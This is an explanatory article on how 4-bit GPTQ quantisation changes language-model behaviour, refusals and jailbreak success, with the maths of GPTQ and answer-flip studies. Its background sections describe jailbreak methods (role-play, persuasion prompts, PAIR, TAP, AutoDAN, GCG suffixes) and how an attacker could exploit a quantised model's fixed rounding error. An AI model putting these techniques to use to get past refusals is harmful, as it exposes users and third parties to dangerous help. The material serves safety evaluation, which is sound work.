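# How 4-bit GPTQ quantisation affects the behaviour and safety of language models and the success of adversarial attacks

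## Background: quantised models, refusals and jailbreak prompts

Quantisation stores a neural network's numbers with fewer bits, so each number can take only a few values. GPTQ (Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2022) quantises a large language model after training, most often to 4 bits per number. The quantised model takes up roughly a quarter of the space and usually scores about as well on standard tests. Most chat models refuse requests for harmful help, and people write prompts, known as jailbreaks, to get that help anyway. Quantisation could disrupt the refusals, the jailbreaks, or both.

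### What the rounding touches

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer mostly multiplies the lists by large tables of numbers called weights, which are set during training. The intermediate results, called activations, change with the prompt. The model then outputs a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

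Write one such multiplication as *y = Wx*, with *W* the weights and *x* the incoming activations. A copy with rounded weights *Ŵ* computes

*Ŵx = Wx + (Ŵ − W)x*

and the last term is the error that the rounding adds at that layer. It depends on *x*, so the same rounded weights can leave the answer to one prompt alone and change the answer to another. Usually the error is too small to change which token comes out on top. Where two tokens nearly tie, it can swap them, and because each new token builds on the ones before it, a single swap can send the rest of the answer somewhere else.

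### Why people use 4-bit models

The first reason to quantise a model is to save memory. A model with 7 billion weights at 16 bits (2 bytes) each needs 14 gigabytes for the weights alone. At 4 bits it needs 3.5 gigabytes, plus some extra numbers that record which values the 4-bit codes stand for. With one 16-bit number per 128 weights, the total is about 3.6 gigabytes. An ordinary gaming graphics card with 8 gigabytes of memory can hold the 4-bit model but not the original. Frantar and colleagues put the 175 billion weights of GPT-3 at 326 gigabytes in 16-bit form (counting in multiples of 1,024), more than any single graphics processor of the time could hold.

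The other reason to quantise a model is speed. To produce each token, the hardware has to read all the weight matrices involved, and at small batch sizes this takes longer than the arithmetic. Storing the weights in fewer bytes therefore speeds up generation, as Jokar (2026) explains in the survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization*.

In 2026, many people get a 4-bit copy of a model without asking for one. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, counted over 200,000 model builds in the GGUF file format on the Hugging Face Hub, the main public library of models. They also found that Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, fetches a 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B by default. Ollama, LM Studio and Jan all use the llama.cpp engine. In September, Hugging Face announced that its own widely used library would run the same GGUF files (*Transformers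 now runs llama.cpp quants*, 2026). GPTQ copies are also publicly available. For example, *QUASAR* (2026) compares public checkpoints (saved sets of weights) that include Red Hat's GPTQ version of Qwen3.5-4B.

Large developers now release 4-bit weights themselves. The *K2-Horizon* (2026) family of open models includes official 4-bit versions, which score 0.6 points below the 16-bit original at 375 billion parameters and 1.1 points below at 32 billion.

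### GPTQ and its neighbours

Four bits can represent 16 values. Most schemes divide the weights into small groups and store a scale *s* for each group, often with an offset *z*. A weight *w* then becomes the whole number *q* = round(*w/s*) + *z*, limited to the range 0 to 15, and the software converts it back to *s*(*q* − *z*). *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026) describes llama.cpp's rounding this way.

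If the weights in a group run from −0.24 to 0.21, sixteen evenly spaced levels are 0.03 apart, and rounding moves no weight by more than 0.015. If the group also contains a single weight of 0.96, the levels are 0.08 apart, and rounding can move the ordinary weights by up to 0.04. Much of the research on 4-bit methods is about coping with such outliers or the errors they cause.

The names in common use mix procedures with formats:

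| Name | What it is | Needs sample text? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding (round-to-nearest, RTN) | Each weight goes to its nearest level | No |
| GPTQ | A procedure that rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error | Yes |
| AWQ | A procedure that rescales the weights that matter most to the activations, then rounds | Yes |
| GGUF | The llama.cpp file format, with variants from about 2 to 8 bits per weight | Optional |
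| NF4 | A fixed set of 16 unevenly spaced levels, packed more densely near zero, from the fine-tuning method QLoRA | No |

The sample text, called calibration data, consists of passages that the method runs through the model to find which errors matter. In their usual 4-bit form, all five round only the weights and leave the activations at higher precision. GPTQ can also be used with different sets of levels. *QUASAR* includes GPTQ checkpoints both in 4-bit integers and in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format that recent Nvidia chips support directly. Two 4-bit copies of the same model can therefore contain different weights and make different mistakes, and a safety result for a GGUF file is at best indirect evidence about GPTQ.

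Plain rounding is the baseline for other quantisation methods. It works well at 8 bits, but Frantar and colleagues found that it did not preserve accuracy under heavier compression, so they looked for a better method.

All of these are normally post-training methods, which compress a finished model, typically in hours. In quantisation-aware training, the developer instead keeps training the model while it computes with rounded weights, so that it learns to work with the rounding error. According to Kimi (2026), Moonshot recently trained Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, this way from the supervised fine-tuning stage onward, with weights in a 4-bit format. For the earlier K2 Thinking, Kimi reported that generation speed roughly doubled, and gave all benchmark results for the 4-bit version.

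With quantisation-aware training, the developer releases the 4-bit weights and can test the safety of the exact model people will run. Other people can apply a post-training method after a model's release, so the developer may have tested only a 16-bit version that many users never run.

Papers sometimes confuse post-training quantisation with quantisation-aware training. *HarmLevelBench* (Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2024), one of the few studies to run jailbreaks against a GPTQ model, describes AWQ as quantisation-aware training. AWQ is a post-training method, as *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) states, so the comparison of AWQ with GPTQ in *HarmLevelBench* is between two post-training methods.

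### How a model comes to refuse

A language model that has only been pretrained on huge amounts of text continues whatever text it is given, and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Developers add this tendency by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. Typically they first train it on harmful requests paired with polite refusals. Then people or other models compare alternative answers, and the developers train the model towards the preferred ones. The preferred answer is a refusal if the request is harmful, and a helpful reply if it only sounds harmful, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer.

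Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights that hold the model's grammar and its knowledge of chemistry, so there is no separate refusal module that quantisation could leave untouched. Companies that serve models over the internet often add filters, but someone who downloads a checkpoint gets only the weights.

Fine-tuning shifts a model's token probabilities so that, after a harmful request, the tokens that open a refusal become more likely than those that open a compliant answer. The margin is wide for some requests and narrow for others. The first few tokens matter a lot because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declines everything would score perfectly on this measure, so careful evaluations also count refusals of harmless requests.

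### How jailbreaks work

The oldest jailbreaks are written in ordinary language. A role-play prompt puts the request in a story or assigns the model a character who would answer. Persuasion prompts instead try to convince the model to comply. The PAP (persuasive adversarial prompts) method rewrites a request using techniques from the study of human persuasion, and Belkhiter and colleagues tested three of them, namely appeals to authority, appeals to logic, and misrepresentation. When such prompts work, they do so through their meaning, and nothing in them depends on the exact values of a model's weights.

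In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses the score to revise the prompt. *HarmLevelBench* ran PAIR with five parallel streams of five rounds each, allowing up to 25 attempts per request. TAP extends this method to a tree, branching each promising prompt into several variations and pruning the weak ones before continuing. Both attacks need only the ability to send prompts and read replies.

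AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to find jailbreak prompts. It starts with a population of readable prompts, recombines and mutates them, and keeps those that make the target model most likely to begin a compliant answer. The attacker needs the target's token probabilities as well as its text to measure that likelihood.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) needs the most access to the model's internals. It appends a string of tokens to the request and improves the string by repeated substitution. At each step, it uses gradients, which estimate how a small change in the input would alter the output, to choose token swaps that should make the model more likely to begin its response by complying. It then tests a batch of these swaps and keeps the best one. The finished suffix often looks like gibberish. Computing the gradients requires the model's weights, so an attacker runs GCG on an open model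 and then, if necessary, tries the suffix on other models.

These attacks depend on the target model's exact weights to very different degrees, so quantisation may affect them differently. A story that jailbreaks the original model should work about as well on the quantised copy. A suffix that an optimiser has tuned against the original's weights might be less likely to work on the copy, though the difference could be slight because the two models are nearly the same.

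### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which a scorer marks the model's output as compliance.

The reported success rate of a jailbreak can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes the average success rate over all attempts from the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the first figure is 10% and the second, with ten attempts per request, is about 65%.

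The harder problem is deciding what counts as compliance, and researchers do it in three ways.

Refusal-phrase matching searches a model's output for stock wording, such as an apology or a statement of inability, and counts any output without it as a successful attack. The method is repeatable and needs little computation, but it misses refusals in unfamiliar words and counts useless or evasive answers as successes. A model badly damaged by quantisation may also produce repetitive nonsense, which the method counts as a success because it contains no refusal phrase.

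A judge model reads the request and the output and assigns a label. The judge in *HarmLevelBench* chose between full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal, and how a study defines the boundaries between these labels greatly affects the measured success rate. For AutoDAN against the unquantised Vicuna 13B model, the success rate was 100% according to human annotators and 98.2% by phrase matching, but the judge found full compliance in only 23.2% of cases.

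Human labels are the usual reference point, although they are slow to collect and annotators disagree. Many papers check the judge against a small human-labelled sample. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) used 97 outputs and found 94.8% agreement. All five errors were safe outputs that the judge labelled harmful. Another check is to compare the labels of two judges. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) used a second model to relabel 11,470 outputs, and its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them.

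The choice of scorer can reverse a ranking of models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes an attack whose success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based scorer, but 64% and 36% according to a ChatGPT judge. Comparing a quantised model with its original is more reliable, provided that the same scorer is used for both, but the risk remains if quantisation changes the style of the answers as well as their substance.

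The software that runs a model can also affect jailbreak success. In a 2026 study summarised in Verma's *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Pape and colleagues changed only the inference engine, keeping the weights, prompts and hardware fixed, and jailbreak success changed by 8.9 percentage points. A GPTQ model often runs on different low-level code from its 16-bit original, so a gap of a few points between them may not come from the rounding.

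### Transferred and direct attacks

A transferred attack is a prompt developed against one model and replayed unchanged on another, while a direct attack is developed against the model on which it is scored. The distinction matters a great deal for PAIR, TAP, AutoDAN and GCG, which fit their prompts to a particular model, but hardly matters for a fixed role-play prompt, which isn't fitted to any.

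In practice, an attacker may know that a service runs a quantised version of a public model, but not which one. They can then prepare prompts on the public original and hope that these also work on the quantised version. An attacker who has the quantised file can attack it directly. If prompts prepared on the original fail on the quantised model, a direct attack is needed to find out why. The quantised model may be more robust, or the prompts may have been fitted to slightly different weights, in which case a new search on the quantised model would succeed as often as before.

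The remaining questions are whether using GPTQ to round a model's weights to 4 bits changes what the model refuses, and whether it changes which attacks work. Answering one question does not necessarily answer the other.

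## How GPTQ reduces weights to 4 bits and where its error falls

GPTQ quantises a model's weight matrices in order, from the first layer to the last. For each matrix, it searches for 4-bit weights that give nearly the same outputs as the original weights on a sample of ordinary text. To do this, it often moves weights further from their original values than plain rounding would. The layer's outputs then change less on text like the sample, but they can change more on other inputs.

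### The objective

Frantar and colleagues treat each layer as a separate least-squares problem. Let *X* hold the activations that enter the layer while the model reads the sample text, with one column per token. GPTQ looks for the 4-bit matrix *Ŵ* that minimises

‖*WX* − *ŴX*‖²

which is the squared difference between the old and new outputs, added up over every output and every token. Each row of *W* produces one output, so the rows do not interact. For a single row *w* and its rounded version *ŵ*, the error equals

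(*ŵ* − *w*) *XXᵀ* (*ŵ* − *w*)ᵀ

The sample text affects this formula only through *XXᵀ*, a square matrix with one row and one column for each of the layer's input channels. The diagonal entries measure how large each channel's activations are, and the other entries measure how far two channels rise and fall together. Doubling this matrix gives the Hessian, *H* = 2*XXᵀ*, the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights.

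Frantar and colleagues calibrated GPTQ on 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each (262,144 tokens in total) from C4, a collection of crawled web pages. *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning* (Williams and Aletras, 2023) describes this amount as customary and notes that more passages bring diminishing gains. The passages are unlabelled, and the sum above does not depend on whether the model's next word is correct, polite or safe.

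The software quantises one block of layers at a time, then runs the calibration text through the quantised block to get the inputs for the next. Later layers therefore adapt to inputs that already carry some error, which Frantar and colleagues found noticeably improved the results. This does not correct the earlier error, because each layer is quantised to match what its original weights would produce from the altered inputs. *The Lattice Geometry of Neural Network Quantization* (Birnick, 2025) explains how to match the original model's outputs instead, as a later method called Qronos does.

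### Rounding one column at a time

Finding the best possible *Ŵ* is an NP-hard problem, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Post-Training Quantization*, point out, so practical methods settle for an approximation. GPTQ works through the matrix column by column. A column holds all the weights that multiply one input channel, one for each output. For each column, the procedure takes four steps:

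1. Round every weight in the column to its nearest level.
2. Work out the rounding error in each row.
3. Adjust the weights in the columns still to come, so that they offset as much of that error as possible on the calibration text.
4. Fix the column and move on to the next.

The third step separates GPTQ from plain rounding, and it has an exact solution. If *w_q* is the weight that the procedure has just rounded, and *H* covers only the columns still open, then the weights in that row should change by

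*δ* = −(*w_q* − quant(*w_q*)) / [*H*⁻¹]_qq × (*H*⁻¹)_:,q

where quant(*w_q*) is the rounded value. The last factor is a column of the inverse Hessian, and it spreads the correction over the other weights according to how their inputs correlate with the input of the rounded weight. If no inputs correlate, the correction is zero and GPTQ reduces to plain rounding.

The formula comes from an earlier method, Optimal Brain Quantization (OBQ), which rounds the weights in a row one at a time, always choosing the one that adds the least error. Each row therefore has its own order and needs its own series of inverse Hessians. Frantar and colleagues found that a fixed order does about as well on large layers, probably because the weights that OBQ leaves until last have few unrounded weights left to compensate for their error. GPTQ uses the same order for all rows, so it updates the inverse once per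 column instead of once per weight. This cuts the running time by a factor equal to the smaller dimension of the matrix, or roughly 4,000 for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. GPTQ compressed OPT-175B, an open model from 2022 with 175 billion weights, in 4.2 hours on a single graphics processor.

### An example with two weights

This example uses invented numbers. A row has two weights, 0.34 and 0.23, and the grid has a step of 0.1. On the calibration text, both inputs have a mean square of 1 and their correlation is 0.8. If rounding changes the weights by *a* and *b*, the mean squared error in the output is *a*² + *b*² + 2 × 0.8 × *ab*.

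Plain rounding gives (0.3, 0.2), which lowers the weights by 0.04 and 0.03. Because the inputs usually move together, the two errors add up. The output error is 0.00442.

GPTQ also rounds the first weight to 0.3. It then raises the second weight by 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, to 0.262, which rounds up to 0.3. The second weight is now 0.07 from its original value, more than twice as far as under plain rounding. Yet the output error drops to 0.00202, because the second weight is too high and the first is too low, so their errors partly cancel. When two inputs nearly always agree, the sum of their weights matters most. That sum is 0.57 originally, 0.5 after plain rounding and 0.6 after GPTQ.

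Now suppose that the two inputs do not correlate on some new text. The cross term disappears, and the error is 0.0025 for plain rounding and 0.0065 for GPTQ. If the inputs tend to have opposite signs, the gap widens further:

| Final weights | Correlation 0.8 (calibration) | Correlation 0 | Correlation −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding: (0.3, 0.2) | 0.00442 | 0.00250 | 0.00058 |
| GPTQ, first weight first: (0.3, 0.3) | 0.00202 | 0.00650 | 0.01098 |
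| GPTQ, second weight first: (0.4, 0.2) | 0.00162 | 0.00450 | 0.00738 |

The pairs (0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.3) break even at a correlation of 0.5. These particular weights make the contrast look large. GPTQ's error, averaged over many pairs of weights with evenly spread rounding errors, would be 32% lower than plain rounding's at a correlation of 0.8 and 32% higher at a correlation of zero.

The order of the columns also matters. In the last row of the table, starting with the second weight gives different final weights and a smaller error on the calibration text. Many GPTQ programs offer an "act-order" option that starts with the channels whose activations are largest, while plenty of other weights can still be adjusted to compensate for the error.

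### Cholesky form and damping

The procedure described so far breaks down in large models because small arithmetic errors build up each time it removes a finished column from the inverse Hessian. Frantar and colleagues found that in models with more than a few billion weights, these errors almost certainly ruined at least a few layers by making the corrections push the remaining weights in the wrong direction.

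The procedure needs only one row of each successive inverse, so GPTQ computes all of these rows in advance with a Cholesky decomposition, which is numerically stable. This decomposition writes a matrix as a triangular matrix times its own transpose. The software also processes 128 columns at a time before it updates the rest of the matrix, which suits graphics processors and does not change the result.

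GPTQ also uses damping, which adds a small constant *λ* to every diagonal entry of *H*. The constant is set to 1% of the average diagonal entry. Damping makes each correction a little smaller than it would be if based on the calibration text alone. As *λ* grows, GPTQ approaches plain rounding. In the example above, *λ* would have to exceed 0.6, or 60% of the diagonal, before the second weight rounded to 0.2 again.

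### Group size and the extra fraction of a bit

Each set of 4-bit codes needs a scale and a zero point, which also take up space. In their main experiments, Frantar and colleagues stored one such pair for each row of a matrix, but GPTQ also works with smaller groups. Usually, 128 consecutive weights in a row share a 16-bit scale and a 4-bit zero point. These 20 extra bits add about 0.16 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model uses about 4.16 bits per weight. Groups of 32 would use about 4.63, and groups of 1,024 about 4.02.

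The extra storage allows finer grids, since an outlier widens the step only within its own group. Halving the step cuts the typical squared error to a quarter. GPTQ can also set a group's scale when it reaches that group, using the weights as updated by earlier corrections. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better. At 3 bits, on the two largest models that Frantar and colleagues tested, groups of 1,024 weights lowered perplexity by about 0.2, and groups of 128 lowered it by another 0.1.

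Even without groups, 4-bit GPTQ raised perplexity far less than plain rounding did. On the WikiText2 test text, OPT-175B had a perplexity of 8.34 at full precision, 8.37 after GPTQ and 10.54 after plain rounding. For the 66-billion-weight OPT model, the figures were 9.34, 9.55 and 110. GPTQ affected small models more, raising the 125-million-weight model's perplexity from 27.65 to 31.12.

### GPTQ as a search for the nearest lattice point

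GPTQ worked well for its first few years, but there was little theory about how large its error could become. In the summer of 2025, two papers independently showed that it matches an algorithm László Babai published in 1986.

Geometrically, each choice of whole-number codes for a row of weights gives a list of outputs on the calibration text, which can be treated as a point in space. These points form a lattice, a regular grid that correlations between inputs stretch and slant. The original weights also give a point, usually between lattice points, and quantising the row well means finding a lattice point close to it. Rounding each weight separately finds the nearest lattice point if the inputs are uncorrelated, because the lattice is then rectangular, but on a slanted lattice it can land on a point some distance away.

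Babai's algorithm divides the lattice into parallel planes, chooses the plane nearest to the target, and repeats this within the chosen plane until one point is left. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, proved that GPTQ makes the same choices if it runs from the last column to the first. Birnick gave a shorter proof. GPTQ's correction to the remaining weights corresponds to projecting the target onto the chosen plane.

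Babai's guarantee on the error therefore carries over to GPTQ. For one row,

error ≤ ¼ × Σ *s_j*² *d_j*

where *s_j* is the grid step for column *j*, and *d_j* is the part of that channel's activity that the columns still open cannot reproduce. In the two-weight example *d* is 0.36 for the first weight and 1 for the second, and the bound is 0.0034. GPTQ's error of 0.00202 is below it, and the error of plain rounding, 0.00442, is above. Chen and colleagues add that the average error should be about a third of the bound if the weights fall evenly between grid points.

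Zhang and colleagues, who call the method OPTQ, found that its total error is exactly the sum of the squared rounding errors at each column, each multiplied by that column's *d_j*. For the example, this gives 0.04² × 0.36 + 0.038² × 1 = 0.00202. The formula helps explain why act-order works. The multiplier *d_j* tends to be small for the first columns, when many others remain to compensate, so it makes sense to round the most active channels then. Finding the best order is NP-hard. Chen and colleagues propose a better rule than act-order, but report only modest gains in accuracy.

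The advantage GPTQ can have over plain rounding depends on how strongly the inputs correlate. Zhang and colleagues consider the extreme case in which all inputs to a layer are identical. In this case, the worst-case output error of plain rounding grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the bound for GPTQ grows only with the square root of that number. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, that is a 64-fold difference.

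The guarantees assume an unlimited grid, but a real 4-bit grid has 16 levels. If a correction pushes a weight past the last level, the software clips it to the end of the range, which can leave a large error. *OptRot* (2025) cites this as the reason a proper worst-case bound is harder to obtain for GPTQ than for plain rounding. Chen and colleagues note that the original GPTQ clips weights and so violates the condition of their theorem. They expect the theorem to apply more directly to formats such as NVFP4, whose groups of 16 weights are small enough to set the scale by the largest weight and avoid clipping.

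### Inputs unlike the calibration text

All of these bounds concern the error on the calibration text. A user's prompt, and a jailbreak in particular, may produce quite different activations. Zhang and colleagues split the expected error on a new input into the average error on the calibration text and a second part. This second part depends on how much the correlations in the new inputs differ from those in the calibration text, and on how far GPTQ has moved the weights.

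GPTQ can move weights much further than plain rounding, which never shifts a weight by more than half a grid step. With 1% damping, Zhang and colleagues' bound allows a typical shift of about five steps. Shifts that large should be rare, but they can arise, for example, when a channel's activations are small during calibration.

In a second example with the same two weights, the second input is always one tenth of the first on the calibration text. The second weight would have to rise by 0.4 to make up for the 0.04 lost on the first. With 1% damping it rises by 0.27, to about 0.5. This is harmless on the calibration text because the second input is so small. But if a new prompt makes both inputs equal to 1, the output is wrong by 0.23, compared with 0.07 for plain rounding.

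Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts*, prove a general condition for when a set of quantised weights with lower error on the calibration text has higher error than another set after the inputs shift. In one case, they changed the integer codes of a 2-bit GPTQ model's weights, which raised the error on the calibration text by 1.78% but lowered the error on a different text by 15.11%.

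In a small calibration sample, two channels may also correlate by chance, and GPTQ will then use a relationship that does not exist elsewhere. *Generalization behavior of OPTQ and the role of regularization* (George and Saab, 2026) shows that damping protects against this. With enough damping, the expected error on new inputs of the same kind is at most a constant times the calibration error plus a penalty for how far the weights have moved.

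For a layer with 4,096 channels and 262,144 calibration tokens, the theorem requires at least 35 times the usual 1% damping to give its guarantee with 95% confidence. The theorem is conservative, so this does not mean that ordinary GPTQ models generalise badly. George and Saab also propose a practical formula, which would set the damping for the same layer at about 25% of the average diagonal entry. In their simulations, which used artificial data with 64 channels and no language model, the 1% rule did well when samples were plentiful but could produce large errors when they were scarce.

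George and Saab's second result holds for any new inputs, including inputs very different from the calibration text. With enough damping, the worst-case error is only a limited factor larger than for plain rounding. However, this result covers a variant of GPTQ that rounds up or down at random, while the version in common use always rounds to the nearest level.

### How much the choice of calibration text matters in practice

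If GPTQ fits the calibration text at the expense of other inputs, changing that text should change the results. Several groups have tested this, mostly on standard benchmarks.

The choice of calibration text has a small effect on perplexity. *LLMC* (2024) reports that GPTQ's perplexity on WikiText2 was about 0.2 lower with calibration text from WikiText2 than with text from the Pile, a broad mixture of sources. Williams and Aletras cite earlier work that also found GPTQ overfitting to its calibration text.

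The most direct evidence at 4 bits comes from *When Calibration Data Matter in Sub-4-Bit Language Model Quantization* (Jiang, Chen and Tian, 2026). They quantised six models of 1.7 to 8 billion weights using two kinds of calibration text, generic text and a mix of generic text and training questions from benchmarks on which 2-bit models had done badly. They measured accuracy on ten tasks and repeated each comparison with four random samples. For 4-bit GPTQ, adding the benchmark questions changed mean accuracy by −0.07 percentage points. At 3 bits the change was +0.23 points, which they could not distinguish from zero.

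At 2 bits, GPTQ reduced all six models to a mean accuracy of 35% or less, so the comparison there is not very informative. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B still worked to some extent at 2 bits, and calibrating it on the benchmark questions raised its accuracy by 2.33 points. This fits the theory, because a coarser grid produces more error that calibration can shift towards or away from particular inputs. At 4 bits, GPTQ calibrated on generic text was already within about a point of the original models, which left little accuracy to recover.

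Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer, seem to be an exception. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that the type of calibration text had a large effect on GPTQ for these models, and that using reasoning text was crucial. The choice mattered relatively little for other methods, such as FlatQuant. This may be because small errors have more chances to build up over long outputs, or because the models' own reasoning text differs more from web pages than short benchmark questions do.

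Mixture-of-experts models may also be more sensitive. They send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, so some experts process little of the calibration text. GPTQ would then have to estimate *H* for those experts from very few tokens. *GSQ* (2026) reports a gain of 2.55 points for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from mixing several kinds of calibration text instead of using only reasoning text, but it used the GSQ method, not GPTQ. Jiang and colleagues tested GPTQ on a mixture-of-experts model, Mixtral-8x7B, at 3 bits. Adding benchmark questions to the calibration text lowered its score on a science exam by 1.39 points, so calibration text that is closer to the test does not always help.

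Together, these experiments suggest that for an ordinary chat model at 4 bits, the mismatch between calibration text and prompts lowers average accuracy only slightly. They do not show whether it has a larger effect on responses to harmful requests. None of the ten tasks in the study by Jiang and colleagues tests refusals, and an average can stay the same while individual answers change. Harmful requests also differ from crawled web pages in format as well as topic, since a chat model receives them inside a template of special tokens that C4 passages do not contain.

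Some researchers choose calibration text to preserve a particular behaviour. *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (2026) assumes that the calibration set determines which activations GPTQ represents accurately. It therefore calibrates on both questions that a model can answer from a passage and questions that it cannot, to preserve how the original model handles the difference. By the same reasoning, calibrating on requests that the model ought to refuse should help preserve its refusals.

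### A fixed error, not random noise

GPTQ makes all its rounding decisions once, before anyone uses the model, so *Ŵ* − *W* is a fixed matrix and the same activations always receive the same error. Engineers often call this error "quantisation noise", which is misleading because the rounding adds no randomness when the model runs. The software still makes random choices when it samples the next token, as it does with the original model.

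The error therefore does not average out over repeated attempts, or even over similar prompts. Suppose the activations for one type of request share a component *μ*, so that each is *x* = *μ* + *r*, where *r* varies from prompt to prompt. The error is then (*Ŵ* − *W*)*μ* + (*Ŵ* − *W*)*r*. The first term is the same for every request of that type, so if it pushes the model towards compliance, it does so each time.

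An attacker can also study GPTQ's error, because the quantised weights stay the same from one query to the next. A defence that added fresh noise to every query would make this harder. Because GPTQ leaves the activations at higher precision, the model's output still varies smoothly with its input, and GCG can still compute the gradients it needs.

The error is fixed within one quantised copy but can differ between copies. A different sample of calibration text, column order, group size or damping constant can produce different weights, as (0.3, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.2) did in the example. A prompt that depends on a narrow margin may therefore work on one GPTQ copy of a model and fail on another.

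### From layer error to refusals

GPTQ's objective has no term for refusals, so it preserves them only to the extent that similar layer outputs lead to similar answers. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured safety losses after quantisation even with harmless calibration data. They blame this kind of objective, although GPTQ was not among the four methods they tested.

Reducing a layer's error does not reliably improve the model's predictions, even on ordinary text. Zhao and colleagues made 560 modified weight matrices for a 3-bit GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each with a lower error on the calibration text than the matrix it replaced. When they swapped these in one at a time, the model's perplexity on held-out text from the same source got worse in 264 cases (47.1%). The errors are smaller at 4 bits, but GPTQ still minimises the same objective.

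Whether an error changes a refusal depends on its direction as well as its size. Let *m* be the model's score for the first token of a refusal minus its score for the first token of a compliant answer. A small error at one layer changes *m* by roughly *g* · (*Ŵ* − *W*)*x*, where *g* is the gradient of *m* with respect to the layer's outputs. An error along *g* can overturn a refusal if it lowers *m* enough, while an equally large error at right angles to *g* has almost no effect. GPTQ does not compute *g* and treats errors in all outputs as equally important.

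Zhang and colleagues raise a similar concern about token scores. The total squared error can be small even when one large error changes which token ranks highest. Ruling that out requires a limit on the largest single error, and they obtain a useful one only for the variant with random rounding. Even that limit applies to one layer at a time. Frantar and colleagues left the output layer of OPT-175B in 16 bits, so errors reached the token scores only after passing through the rest of the network, and no limit discussed here covers the resulting errors in those scores.

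In AWQ and GPTQ models, Kadadekar found 1.39 times as much quantisation error in safety-associated neurons, which respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, as in other neurons. However, this extra error did not predict which models would lose refusals. Frantar and colleagues mainly measured accuracy and called for a thorough study of how compression affects other properties, particularly bias.

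The theory bounds the size of the error but does not give its sign, so it is equally consistent with a 4-bit model that refuses more often than the original and one that refuses less often. It also allows for a model that refuses just as often but declines different requests.

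## Comparing a model's answers before and after quantisation

GPTQ's error bounds do not show which answers change, so researchers give the same inputs to the original model and its quantised copy and compare the outputs item by item. Most of these comparisons use multiple-choice questions or ordinary text, where nobody has to judge whether a reply counts as a refusal. The researchers' explanations for changed answers also apply to refusals.

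### Flips

Average accuracy can hide changes in a model's answers, because a newly wrong answer and a newly right one cancel out. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted these changes. They called an answer that goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right a flip, and did not include changes from one wrong answer to another in that definition.

They tested five chat models with several quantisation methods and found that accuracy mostly stayed within one percentage point of the original. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in many subjects, 4-bit GPTQ with groups of 128 weights gave these results:

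| Model | Original accuracy | Change in accuracy (points) | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 47.21% | −0.58 | 8.26% |
| Llama-2-13B chat | 53.54% | −0.14 | 6.49% |
| Llama-2-70B chat | 63.17% | −0.45 | 4.26% |
| Yi-6B chat | 62.95% | −1.53 | 9.36% |
| Yi-34B chat | 74.89% | −1.71 | 7.05% |

With 4-bit AWQ, slightly fewer answers flipped, between 4.05% and 7.66%. With 8-bit GPTQ, no more than 1.4% flipped, so most of the flips in the table come from the coarser 4-bit grid.

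For Llama-2-13B, the figures imply that about 33 of every 1,000 answers went from right to wrong and 32 went from wrong to right. This near balance is surprising, because a right answer that changes always becomes wrong, while a wrong answer that changes can move to another wrong option. Dutta and colleagues explain it by the gap in probability between the model's first and second choices, which on MMLU averaged 0.72 for this model when the answer was right and 0.435 when it was wrong. Wrong answers were therefore easier to change. GPTQ changed 14.4% of them, compared with 6.1% of the right ones, and nearly half of the changed wrong answers became right.

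Flips can matter even when accuracy barely changes. All five GPTQ models scored lower than their originals on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4 graded out of ten. Llama-2-70B's score fell from 7.43 to 6.80, although it had lost less than half a point on MMLU. Some of the smaller differences may be noise in GPT-4's grading.

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much the answers of a model and its quantised copy can differ when their scores are equal. If both score 60%, the share of questions that both answer correctly can be anywhere from 20% to 60%. The experiments used llama.cpp formats, but the arithmetic applies to any quantisation method, and to refusal rates as well as accuracy.

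A very small model can change many of its answers while its score barely moves. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, applied simulated plain rounding to Qwen3-0.6B and compared the results with an 8-bit reference copy. The 6-bit copy scored 49.8% and the reference 49.5%, but their answers differed on 15.8% of the questions, counting every change. At 4 bits, half of the answers changed and accuracy fell to 36.8%.

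### Measuring the change in probabilities

A flip count misses any shift too small to change the top choice. Two other measures use all of the model's probabilities. Let *p*(*v*) be the original model's probability for the next token *v*, and *q*(*v*) the quantised model's. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |*p*(*v*) − *q*(*v*)|

and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

KL = Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*))

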